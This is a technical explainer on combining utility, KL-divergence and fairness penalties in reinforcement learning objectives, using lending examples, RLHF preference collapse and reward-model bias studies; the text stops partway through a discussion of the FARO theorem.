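# Fairness penalties in reinforcement learning: combining utility, KL divergence and fairness in one objective

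## The objective and its three terms

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions by acting, receiving a number that records how well things went, and adjusting so that actions with higher numbers become more likely. If that number is the whole objective, training can raise it in ways that serve one group of people much worse than another. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to prevent this by adding a fairness penalty to the objective. Many systems already have another penalty that keeps the new decision rule close to an old one, so training has to balance three aims.

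Take a lender that decides on one applicant after another. It sees an applicant's income, credit history and requested amount, and it approves or rejects. If it approves, it finds out later whether the borrower repaid. The lender's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it sees into a probability of approval. The lender wants profit. It also has a scorecard that has worked tolerably for years, and it would rather not end up with a rule that looks nothing like it. And it should treat two groups of applicants, say men and women, alike. One line holds all of this:

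J(π) = U(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − λ·F(π)

U(π), the utility, is the expected total profit. KL(π‖π_ref) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref, here the old scorecard. F(π), the fairness term, measures unfairness, for example the gap between the approval rates of men and women. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest J.

The KL weight β and the fairness weight λ determine how much utility is worth giving up for a given reduction in KL divergence or unfairness. Suppose profit is in dollars, F is the gap in approval rates as a fraction, and λ is 50,000. Leaving the KL term aside, closing a ten-point gap adds 5,000 to J, so closing it raises J overall only if it reduces profit by less than $5,000. For the same reason, a value of λ can't be copied from one system to another. If the lender starts to record profit in thousands of dollars, the same λ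 becomes a thousand times as strict.

### How a policy learns from a sequence of decisions

Lending is sequential because today's decisions affect future applicants. The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, build a small MDP for loans. The state is the bank's belief about how likely an applicant is to repay, which the bank keeps as running counts of good and bad marks. A repaid loan adds a good mark and a default adds a bad one. A rejection can also add to the bad marks, since the applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a worse rate and end up poorer. The bank's reward is its expected profit less an allowance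 for risk. The applicant's reward is 1 if the bank offers a loan and 0 if it does not.

U adds up what the bank earns, while F usually compares what the applicants get. *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards*, a short workshop abstract, makes this distinction with three separate objectives: the decision-maker's utility, the individual's benefit, and the difference in benefit between protected groups.

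The return is the sum of rewards over the whole sequence, with later rewards counting for less. For instance, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a dollar earned a hundred steps from now is worth about 37 cents. U(π) is the average return when the lender follows π.

Most of the relevant methods use a policy gradient to raise U. The policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to make good actions more probable. The size and sign of each adjustment depend on the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Suppose the lender approves 40% of a certain kind of applicant, an approval brings in $50 on average and a rejection brings in nothing. The average is then $20, so approving has an advantage of +$30 and rejecting has an advantage of −$20, and training makes approval more probable.

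If it pushes too hard, one lucky batch of repayments can wreck the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the most common remedy, removes the incentive for large steps. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, give the compact form. Let R be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

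min( R·A, clip(R, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where "clip" cuts R off at the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the lender in the example gains nothing within this update from raising its approval probability past 0.48, which is 1.2 times 0.40.

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is a prompt, the action is an answer, and a reward model or an automatic checker supplies the score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is popular for training them because it computes advantages without a second network to estimate the average score. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and subtracts the average score from each, usually dividing by the standard deviation as well. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two have a positive advantage and the last two a negative one. The "group" in the name is this set of answers, not a group of people as in discussions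 of fairness.

### What KL divergence measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions. For a single situation the formula is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a)·ln[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]

with the sum running over the possible actions a. For a whole policy, one averages this over situations.

Suppose the old scorecard approves 50% of a certain kind of applicant and the new policy approves 80%. Then KL = 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. If the new policy approved 60% instead, the divergence would be 0.020. A change three times as large therefore makes the divergence nearly ten times as large, and small departures are barely penalized. The order of the two policies also matters, and swapping them in the first case gives 0.223. If the scorecard never approves this kind of applicant, any chance of approval under the new policy makes the divergence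 infinite.

### Three distances with one name

Papers on fair reinforcement learning often mention KL divergence, but they do not always mean the KL term in J. When they mean something else, they are comparing against a different policy.

In J, and in most fine-tuning of language models, that policy is a fixed reference, usually the model before this stage of training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give three reasons for the penalty. It makes flaws in the reward harder to exploit, preserves variety in the answers, and gives the optimisation a well-defined solution. Without a fairness term, that solution multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the scorecard approves half and an approval is worth one unit more than a rejection, then β = 5 gives an approval rate of 55%, β = 1 gives 73% and β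 = 0.5 gives 88%. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) uses the same penalty and derives from it a limit on how far any group's rates can drift from those of the reference model.

Other papers measure the distance to the previous version of the same policy. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, keeps this distance within a limit called the "trust region". La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* that this limit is meant to avoid drastic policy changes that disrupt learning, and that PPO's clipping has a similar effect by capping probability ratios. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies a trust region to several agents that update one after another. Each agent's new policy must stay within a set KL divergence of its previous one, and the algorithm computes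 the update using a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the KL limit.

A trust region limits how far a policy moves in each update, but small updates can still add up to a large change. Suppose the limit is a KL divergence of 0.03 per update. The lender can raise its approval rate from 50% to 60%, then to 70%, then to 80%, and each step stays below the limit in either direction of the divergence. After these three updates, the policy's divergence from the original scorecard is 0.193. A penalty against π_ref controls this total distance.

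In offline training, which uses a fixed set of past decisions and cannot try new ones, the KL divergence is measured from the policy that produced the data. A lender that has never made a loan above $50,000 has no evidence of how such loans turn out, but its value network may still assign them a high value. *TriAlign* (2026), a method for personalised language models, addresses this problem by maximising estimated return plus a λ-weighted fairness bonus while keeping the KL divergence from the policy that produced the data under a limit. The limit guards against overly optimistic estimates of both utility and fairness.

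The purposes can overlap. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a trained policy at inference time, without retraining it, and keeps the adjusted policy close to the original. This preserves the original's competence. It also keeps the estimate of the fairness gain reliable, because that estimate is based on the situations the original policy encounters, and a policy that strays far will encounter different ones.

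### Measures of disparity

Most authors define F as the difference between two groups' averages of some quantity, but they disagree about which quantity to average. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses Δ_t = μ¹_t − μ⁰_t, where μ is a group's average benefit at step t, and requires the size of Δ_t to stay under a small tolerance at every step.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. If the lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the disparity is 0.15. The lender can compute this from its own records without knowing who would have repaid. Over a sequence of decisions, it still has to choose which records to count. Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues, in *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning*, compare approval probabilities over a history of decisions. In practice they use a sliding window of the most recent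 ones, since the full history takes too much computation to process. The lending simulation in *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) uses the difference in the number of loans that have gone to each group. Because this measure counts loans rather than measuring approval rates, a small group will appear disadvantaged next to a large one even if the lender approves everybody. The same approval can also widen or narrow the difference, depending on who received loans earlier.

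Wen and colleagues define demographic parity as applicants in both groups receiving equal average cumulative reward over the whole future. They show that in some MDPs no policy achieves it. If an applicant's reward depends only on the decision, as with a loan offer, a fair policy always exists, because approving everyone with the same probability achieves parity, although that policy isn't useful. They also show that the best fair policy sometimes has to randomise, which the best unconstrained policy in an MDP never needs to do.

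Equal true positive rates, also known as equality of opportunity, requires the lender to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. For example, if 80 of 100 men would repay and 60 of those 80 get loans, while 40 of 100 women would repay and 30 of those 40 get loans, both true positive rates are 75%. If nobody else gets a loan, the approval rates are 60% for men and 30% for women, so the policy satisfies equality of opportunity but is far from equalizing approval rates.

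A lender sees repayment only for people it approved, which makes it difficult to compare true positive rates between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap computed on those people alone is zero under any policy, because everyone in the calculation was approved and the rate is therefore 100% in both groups. A penalty based on that gap would have no effect. The researchers instead use a prediction model to fill in the missing outcomes, which calls for a tighter requirement to allow for the model's errors. For some measures, the visible gap has to stay below half the tolerance, and the condition for true positive rates is stricter still.

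Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, state it for sequences: at each step, the probability of every action must stay the same if the person's sensitive attribute had been different all along, with past actions and all the chance influences on that person held fixed. In symbols, with Z the attribute, z its actual value and z′ any other,

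P(A_t under Z = z′) = P(A_t under Z = z), for every action and every z′

Zhang and colleagues' motivating case is a trial in which a program chose each week between automated calls and a live counsellor for patients at risk of misusing opioids. Deleting ethnicity from the inputs would not make such a program fair. They cite evidence that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, and a program that treats low reported pain as low need would assign them counsellors less often. So the hypothetical patient must also have the pain score they would have reported as a member of another group. Researchers cannot observe that score and must estimate it from a causal model, so this measure requires the strongest assumptions, while demographic parity and equal true positive rates rest on statistical association alone.

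Equal expected return compares the rewards groups receive over time rather than the decisions made about them. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) requires that the expected discounted returns of two groups differ by no more than a set amount. It also gives a two-state example in which no policy can change the gap. One group starts in a state with a steady reward and never leaves it, while the other starts in a state with no reward and never leaves that. F is then constant and its gradient is zero, so λ has no effect on the policy, however large it is.

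The meanings of fairness labels vary from paper to paper. La Malfa and colleagues use "demographic parity" for equal expected reward between agents who differ only in a sensitive attribute, which is much closer to Chi and colleagues' return parity than to equal approval rates. Their version of counterfactual fairness swaps the attribute and compares expected rewards, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare action probabilities. The gap can also be replaced with a welfare function, which combines everyone's returns into one number and gives more weight to those who have less.

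### Equal at every step, unequal in the end

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, have an example that takes two rounds of lending.

| | Blue group | Red group |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0 of 1 approved | 0 of 100 approved |
| Second round | 100 of 100 approved | 1 of 1 approved |
| Both rounds | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 |

Both groups have an approval rate of 0% in the first round and 100% in the second. Any measure that adds up the gaps round by round is therefore zero, which counts as perfect fairness. Yet over the two rounds, 99% of blue applicants got a loan, compared with 1% of red applicants.

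Equal long-run approval rates can also come with unequal rates within a round. With the second round unchanged, the bank would have had to approve 99 of the 100 red applicants in the first round, while rejecting the only blue one, for the red group to reach 100 of 101 as well. The long-run rates would then match exactly, but the first-round rates would differ by 99 percentage points. The two kinds of parity are different goals, and with these applicants the bank could have met both only by approving the blue applicant in the first round.

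Xu and colleagues define a group's long-term benefit rate as its total approvals over time divided by its total applications. Their objective is U(π) − λ·b(π)², where b is the difference in that rate between the groups.

Even this measures loans, which do not always benefit the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose borrowers gain credit score when they repay and lose it when they default. If repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 100, for example, a loan raises the expected score only of people who repay more than two times in three. A bank that has to match approval rates may run out of such people in the poorer group. Each further loan then lowers the group's average score, and enough of them leave the group worse off than no loans would. They proved that equal approval rates and equal true positive rates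 can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the score distributions. Under a mild assumption, pure profit maximisation never causes decline.

In that last result, "harm" means a fall in the group's own score. A group can also gain and still end up far behind another, as Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulating Eutopia*. They simulated lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women with starting wealth based on census data. In their simulator, a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so no group can get poorer, but wealthier groups apply more often and past approvals encourage new applications. When they trained a lender with a penalty on the gap in true positive rates, the gap in approval rates soon fell to 0.01, after which the penalty had nothing left to act on. The men, who started out richer, filed four times as many applications and received four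 times as many loans per person. The final wealth gap was about 1,087, only slightly smaller than the 1,181 under a lender trained on profit alone. A penalty on the wealth gap itself reduced it to 46.5.

All three figures come from a learner that accounts for how applicants react to its policy, in a simulator whose designers wrote the rule that greater wealth leads to more applications. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about real banks. The mechanism is plausible enough, though, and does not depend on these details. A penalty on decisions stops having an effect once the decisions look equal, even while the outcomes keep diverging.

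### Gaps and ratios

F also requires a choice between measuring the disparity as an absolute gap or as a ratio. Suppose men earn a return of 10 under some policy and women a return of 6, so the absolute gap is 4 and the ratio is 0.6. If both returns are halved, to 5 and 3, the gap falls to 2 but the ratio stays at 0.6. The policy is then twice as fair by the absolute gap and equally fair by the ratio, even though women, whom the measure is meant to protect, have lost half their return.

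A penalty on the absolute gap can reward halving everyone's returns. Suppose utility is the average return, which falls from 8 to 4, and leave out the KL term. J then goes from 8 − 4λ to 4 − 2λ, so the halved policy scores higher for any λ above 2. For those λ, scaling all returns down to zero scores higher still, with J = 0. If the policy can easily make everyone worse off but can't easily help the women, training with a strong enough penalty will make everyone worse off.

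The ratio also has faults. It becomes unstable when the smaller number is close to zero, and it is the same for 2 against 1 as for 2,000 against 1,000. It is therefore sensible to report both the gap and the ratio, along with each group's level. Palit and colleagues report both a wealth gap and a ratio of the two groups' wealth growth, and one of their results shows why both are useful. A standard policy-gradient learner with a penalty on the wealth gap had an average gap of 745, compared with about 3,138 for the same learner trained on profit alone. But its growth ratio was 0.19, meaning that women's wealth had grown about five times as fast as men's. The learner had overcorrected, and its profit was also about two thirds lower.

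### Where the fairness term came from

Work on fairness in MDPs goes back at least to 2017, when Jabbari and colleagues proposed a fairness constraint. Wen and colleagues later pointed out that the optimal policy always satisfies this constraint, so there is no real trade-off between utility and fairness. In 2018, Liu and colleagues mainly studied hard constraints, but they also tried fairness as a penalty term in the objective and found the same qualitative behaviour. Their model had a single round of feedback and no policy gradient.

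*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) is an early case that uses both a fairness penalty and a policy gradient, applied to ranking search results. If a search returns ten job candidates, five men with a relevance of 0.89 and five women with 0.88, sorting by relevance puts all the men on top. With the position weights used in the paper's experiments, in which attention falls off with the logarithm of the rank, the women then receive about 54% of the men's exposure, although their relevance is only 0.01 lower.

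One ranking method samples rankings from a learned distribution, so that exposure can shift gradually. It defines disparity as the excess exposure, relative to merit, of the more deserving group. The original problem set a limit on disparity, which was then replaced by a penalty, so that the policy maximises utility minus λ times disparity, with λ fixed by hand. Because both terms are built from averages over sampled rankings, their gradients can be estimated by the same sampling method. In a test with artificial data, one of two input features was corrupted for the minority group only. As λ rose, the learned model came to rely on the uncorrupted feature. A method that corrected the rankings after training became less fair as its λ rose, because it relied on relevance estimates that were already biased.

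To keep the policy from settling too early, Singh and Joachims added a third term that rewards the entropy, or spread, of the distribution defined by the document scores. Up to a constant, this bonus equals a KL penalty with the uniform distribution as π_ref, so their objective already had the form of J.

*Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (Yadav, Du and Joachims, 2019) extended the approach to learning from clicks, which are a biased measure of relevance because people click on what they see first. Neither ranking paper dealt with decisions that change the people they affect. Wen and colleagues addressed such decisions the same year, using constraints instead of a penalty. Xu and colleagues later applied the weighted penalty to MDPs and trained with PPO. By 2025, La Malfa and colleagues were adding a λ-weighted disparity term directly to PPO's loss, in a game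 where some players move more slowly than others.

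## How the KL term and the fairness term act on each other

The same fairness weight can nearly halve a disparity in one training run and barely change it in another, depending on the KL weight β, because reward, fairness and the reference policy all affect the same probabilities. For the simplest kind of fairness term, a short formula gives the best policy exactly and shows how the effect of the fairness weight depends on β.

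### A cost for each decision

Suppose each decision has an unfairness score c that does not depend on any other decision. For example, a language model's answer might score 1 if it contains a stereotype and 0 if it doesn't. F is then the average of c, so the fairness term can be merged with the reward. Training maximises the average of V = r − λc, minus β times the KL divergence.

For a single situation, the best policy has the form already given for reward alone, with r − λc in place of the reward:

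π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp( (r(a) − λ·c(a)) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives V(a) = β·ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + β·ln Z. Put this into J, and the π_ref terms cancel:

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. J therefore has a unique maximum at π = π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the strict concavity of its objective to derive the same optimum without a fairness cost.

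The formula covers one decision, or a whole answer treated as one action. When decisions affect later states, the exponential form stays the same, but V also has to contain the expected value of everything that follows, including later fairness and KL penalties.

Reward and fairness enter the formula only through r/β and λ/β. Multiplying the reward, β and λ all by ten therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, while multiplying only β by ten cuts both ratios to a tenth and weakens the effect of both terms. In the stereotype example with λ = 0.5, the penalty multiplies the odds of a stereotyped answer by exp(−0.5/β), which is 0.95 at β = 10, 0.61 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 0.1. Readers therefore need β as well as λ to judge how strongly a published penalty affects the policy.

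### A penalty on the gap

Whether approving one more woman makes the lender's policy fairer depends on how many men and women the policy already approves, so a gap in approval rates can't be treated as a fixed penalty per decision. The formula still applies, but the penalty in it now depends on the policy.

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants. The old scorecard approves 70% of the men and 40% of the women. Approving a man earns 1 unit of profit on average, approving a woman loses 0.2 units, and a rejection earns nothing. F is g², where g is the men's approval rate p_m minus the women's approval rate p_w. Utility and KL divergence are averages over all applicants.

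If the lender raises p_m by a small amount δ, g² grows by 2gδ, so the penalty grows by 2λgδ. Men are half the applicants, so this works out at a charge of 4λg for each man approved. By the same reasoning, each woman approved earns a subsidy of 4λg. At the optimum,

ln[ p_m/(1−p_m) ] = ln(0.7/0.3) + (1 − 4λg)/β

ln[ p_w/(1−p_w) ] = ln(0.4/0.6) + (−0.2 + 4λg)/β

The right side of the equations depends on the gap g, which is itself determined by the two rates on the left. The optimum is therefore a fixed point, where putting the gap into the equations gives the same gap back. There is exactly one, because assuming a larger gap increases the charge and subsidy, which makes the resulting gap smaller.

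With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, a first guess of 0.51 for the gap produces a gap of 0.09, and using 0.09 as the next guess produces 0.44. The guesses keep overshooting, but by less each time, and converge to 0.29. With λ = 1 this iteration never converges, but a solution still exists near 0.20, and bisection will find it.

| β | λ | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
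| old scorecard | – | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

At β = 1, the penalty cuts the gap from 0.51 to 0.29 and lowers utility by about 14%. At β = 10, the same λ cuts the gap only from 0.33 to 0.30, the scorecard's original gap. Raising λ to 5 restores λ/β to its value at β = 1 and cuts the gap to 0.17. This is lower than the 0.29 at β = 1 because the reward, which favours men, now has only a tenth of its earlier weight relative to the KL term. Utility also falls below the scorecard's.

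Raising β also shrinks the gap without any fairness term. In the two rows with λ = 0, the gap falls from 0.51 to 0.33 as β rises from 1 to 10, almost as much as the penalty reduced it at β = 1. In this example the reward is more lopsided than the scorecard, so a policy that stays close to the scorecard has a smaller gap.

### Bias from the reference policy

The opposite case is a fair reward and a biased scorecard. Suppose an approval earns 1 unit for men and women alike, and λ is zero. The formula then multiplies both groups' odds of approval by exp(1/β). The scorecard's odds are 7 to 3 for men and 2 to 3 for women, so men's odds are 3.5 times women's, and this ratio is the same for every β. At β = 1 the lender approves 86% of the men and 64% of the women, though it has no financial reason to treat them differently.

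The KL term preserves whatever bias the reference has, which helps when the reward is more biased than the reference but is an obstacle when the reward is less biased. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds that preserving the variety of a model's answers helps if the base model is capable but hinders learning if it is weak.

The lender could also replace the reference with a policy that approves men and women at the same rate. The KL term then acts as a fairness penalty, so raising β narrows the gap instead of preserving it. Among such policies, the one closest to the old scorecard in KL divergence approves 55.5% of each group. With this policy as π_ref, β = 1 and no fairness term, the gap is 0.27 and utility is 0.34, about the same as with the biased scorecard and λ = 0.5. Raising β to 10 reduces the gap to 0.03 and utility to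 0.23.

Buyl and De Bie (2021) built a fairness penalty on this idea in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection*. Their models predict links in a network, such as friendships or matches between job seekers and vacancies, and do not use reinforcement learning. Their method finds the fair model nearest to the current one and adds the KL divergence between the two to the training loss. This fair model has the same exponential form as π*, with a weight for each fairness condition in place of λ.

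In the demographic-parity version of the fairness penalty, the target changes as the model changes. If the lender went from approving 55.5% of applicants in every group to approving 80%, the gap between groups would stay at zero, and so would the penalty. A KL penalty towards a fixed fair reference would still penalise the change, because it restrains all movement away from the reference, fair or unfair, with a single weight.

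### Preference collapse

In the fine-tuning of language models, the groups are often people who disagree about which answer is better. The usual reward model turns their disagreement into a difference in scores. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, asked whether the fine-tuned model then gives the two answers in those proportions. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

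A model fine-tuned with a KL penalty generally doesn't give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. At β = 1, its odds of giving A rather than B are the reference model's odds times the human odds. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. If the reference gives A 99 times as often as B, the fine-tuned model gives A 99.3% of the time, and the people who prefer B almost never see their answer. If the reference gives B 99 times as often as A, the fine-tuned model gives A only 1.5% of the time, even though most people prefer it.

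Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training practically disregards minority preferences. The arithmetic shows that the suppressed answer is the one the reference model rarely gives, which is not necessarily the one the minority prefers. Xiao and colleagues also show that the bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family does not remove it.

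As evidence, they sampled pairs of answers from two models of the time, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model nearly always gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text falls exponentially with its length. This makes the finding weaker evidence about opinions than it first appears. People can express the same view in countless ways, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of how often the model expresses that view.

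Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the best policy match the reward model's preference proportions exactly. Used alone, the bonus raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token, to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under KL training. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the KL penalty had kept the model away from them. The researchers therefore retained the penalty for answers that are unlikely under the reference model and used the entropy bonus for the rest. The divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

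*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines the effect of β's size. If a share p of people prefer an answer, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref·p^(1/β). Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and β = 0.1, an 80 to 20 split in preferences becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the trained policy.

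Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term for this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the KL term only opposes it. The formula supports the 2026 paper on this point, because as β falls towards zero the KL term disappears and all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer.

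*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a further problem with small β when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution. A policy with a slightly higher share of correct answers then scores better on the objective, however far it is from the base model, and such policies tend to repeat a few safe answers.

Raising β does not solve this, because it pulls the model back toward the reference's own biases. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but the reference gives A only 30% of the time. The fine-tuned model gives A almost always at β = 0.1, 63% of the time at β = 1, and 33% of the time at β = 10. Some β between 0.1 and 1 yields 80%, but the value needed will be different for the next question.

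Slocum and colleagues' solution is to weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately. The entropy part rewards variety in the model's own answers, and the cross-entropy part penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model. In the example above, an entropy weight of 1 and a cross-entropy weight of 0.1 make the model give A 79% of the time.

They tested the idea on Mistral-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same optimum but doesn't require running reinforcement learning. Their method increased variety with less loss of quality than sampling at a higher temperature, the usual approach. Quality fell as they approached exact proportionality, so they chose a compromise. One reason for the fall may be that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. A model that reproduces every disagreement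 in proportion will reproduce the raters' mistakes as well as the minority's views.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the optimum does too. This is a weak guarantee against collapse, because it holds even if a minority view has a probability of only 0.0001%.

### Bias in the reward model

In the preceding examples, the reward was given. In language models, it usually comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons, and several studies have looked for group bias in these reward models.

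Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on a standard benchmark and on a machine translation of it into African American Language. They measured how often each model scored the benchmark's preferred answer higher. All 17 were less accurate on the translated texts, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one mainstream English exchange, a model ranked a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN above an answer that gave the PIN. It reversed that ranking when the exchange was translated.

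Mire and colleagues also found that every model scored mainstream English answers higher than their translations into African American Language. On texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers scored these texts without a prompt, which is not how reward models normally work, but the reversal in nine models still suggests that part of the original result reflects awkward machine translation.

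*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) later gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, each with the same correct answer. Eight scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in the African American dialect. Together, the two studies provide stronger evidence for a loss of accuracy on the African American dialect than for a consistent penalty against it.

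Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared groups who ask different questions. They gave eight reward models 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight disciplines, from physics to quantitative finance, and treated the disciplines as social groups. They assumed that expert-written abstracts are equally good in every field, so a fair model should give each field the same average score, but none of the eight did. Depending on the model, the largest difference between fields was about 10% to 263% of the model's average score. The two models at the top of a popular leaderboard had the smallest differences.

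With 16,000 abstracts, however, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The percentages are hard to compare, because reward scores have no natural zero and adding a constant to all of them would change every percentage. An academic discipline is also a rather distant proxy for a demographic group.

Reward models can also inherit bias from their base language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about love and friendship. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

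These differences are in values, not in the treatment of groups, but they affect how J behaves. Developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same base model, so a bias in that model can enter J through both the reward and π_ref. The KL term does not protect against a bias shared in this way.

### Constraints on the reward model

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO) leaves J as it is and tries to make the reward fair before fine-tuning starts. For each pair of answers in the training data, a reward model implies a probability that the answer people preferred is the better one. FARO requires the average probability to be nearly the same for every group. This equalises how confidently the model ranks answers for each group, which is close to the accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured.

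This version is called demographic parity. Another, equalised odds, makes the same comparison separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. A third, called counterfactual fairness, compares groups among people who share a permitted attribute such as age. It uses no causal model, so it is a much weaker condition than the one Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual fairness.

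Training minimises the usual ranking loss plus a weighted sum of the violations, and raises the weights while a limit is exceeded. FARO compares every group with one anchor group to keep the number of comparisons manageable. If two other groups may each differ from the anchor by up to 0.05, they may differ from each other by up to 0.10.

A first guarantee limits how unfair the finished reward model can be. The limit has three parts, which come from imperfect optimisation, the number of training rounds and the size of the smallest group. The proof relies on convexity, which neural networks lack, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the language models in the experiments. On a simpler task, predicting employment from US census data, the constraint reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, while accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. Adjusting the predictions after training reduced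 the gap only to 0.026.

### A limit on drift

With Δ as the largest disparity between groups, FARO's limit on drift from the reference model is

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π_ref) + √( 2·KL(π‖π_ref) )

In the lending example at β = 1 without a fairness term, the KL divergence is 0.039. The limit is then 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58. The actual gap is 0.51, so the limit is informative here.

The limit soon stops being informative as the KL divergence grows. Two rates cannot differ by more than 1, and the square-root term alone reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), so the limit then allows any gap. If the reference already has a gap of 0.30, this happens at 0.245 nats. For a language model, the KL divergence of an answer adds up over its tokens, so an answer of 200 tokens reaches 0.5 nats with an average of only 0.0025 per token. A small β lets the KL divergence grow, which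 weakens the paper's suggestion that even very aggressive fine-tuning, with β close to zero, cannot make fairness arbitrarily worse.

The limit still holds for two groups of equal size, but it can also fail for a small group. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the probability of any event differs between two policies by at most √(KL/2). It applies this bound to events across all prompts, whereas a group's approval rate is a proportion within that group.

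Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants, and the reference policy approves 50% of everyone. Fine-tuning cuts the small group's approval rate to 10% and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The KL divergence is 0.368 within that group but 0.018 when averaged over all applicants. The formula therefore limits the gap in approval rates to 0.19, but the actual gap is 0.40. A correct limit has to divide the average KL divergence by the group's share of the population, so it is loosest for the smallest groups.

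### From a fair reward to a fair policy

FARO's central theorem states that fairness passes from the reward to the policy. It compares two policies fine-tuned from the same reference with the same β, one with a FARO reward and one with an ordinary reward trained on the same data. Up to a small slack ε_T,

Δ(π_fair) ≤ Δ(π_plain) + ε_T

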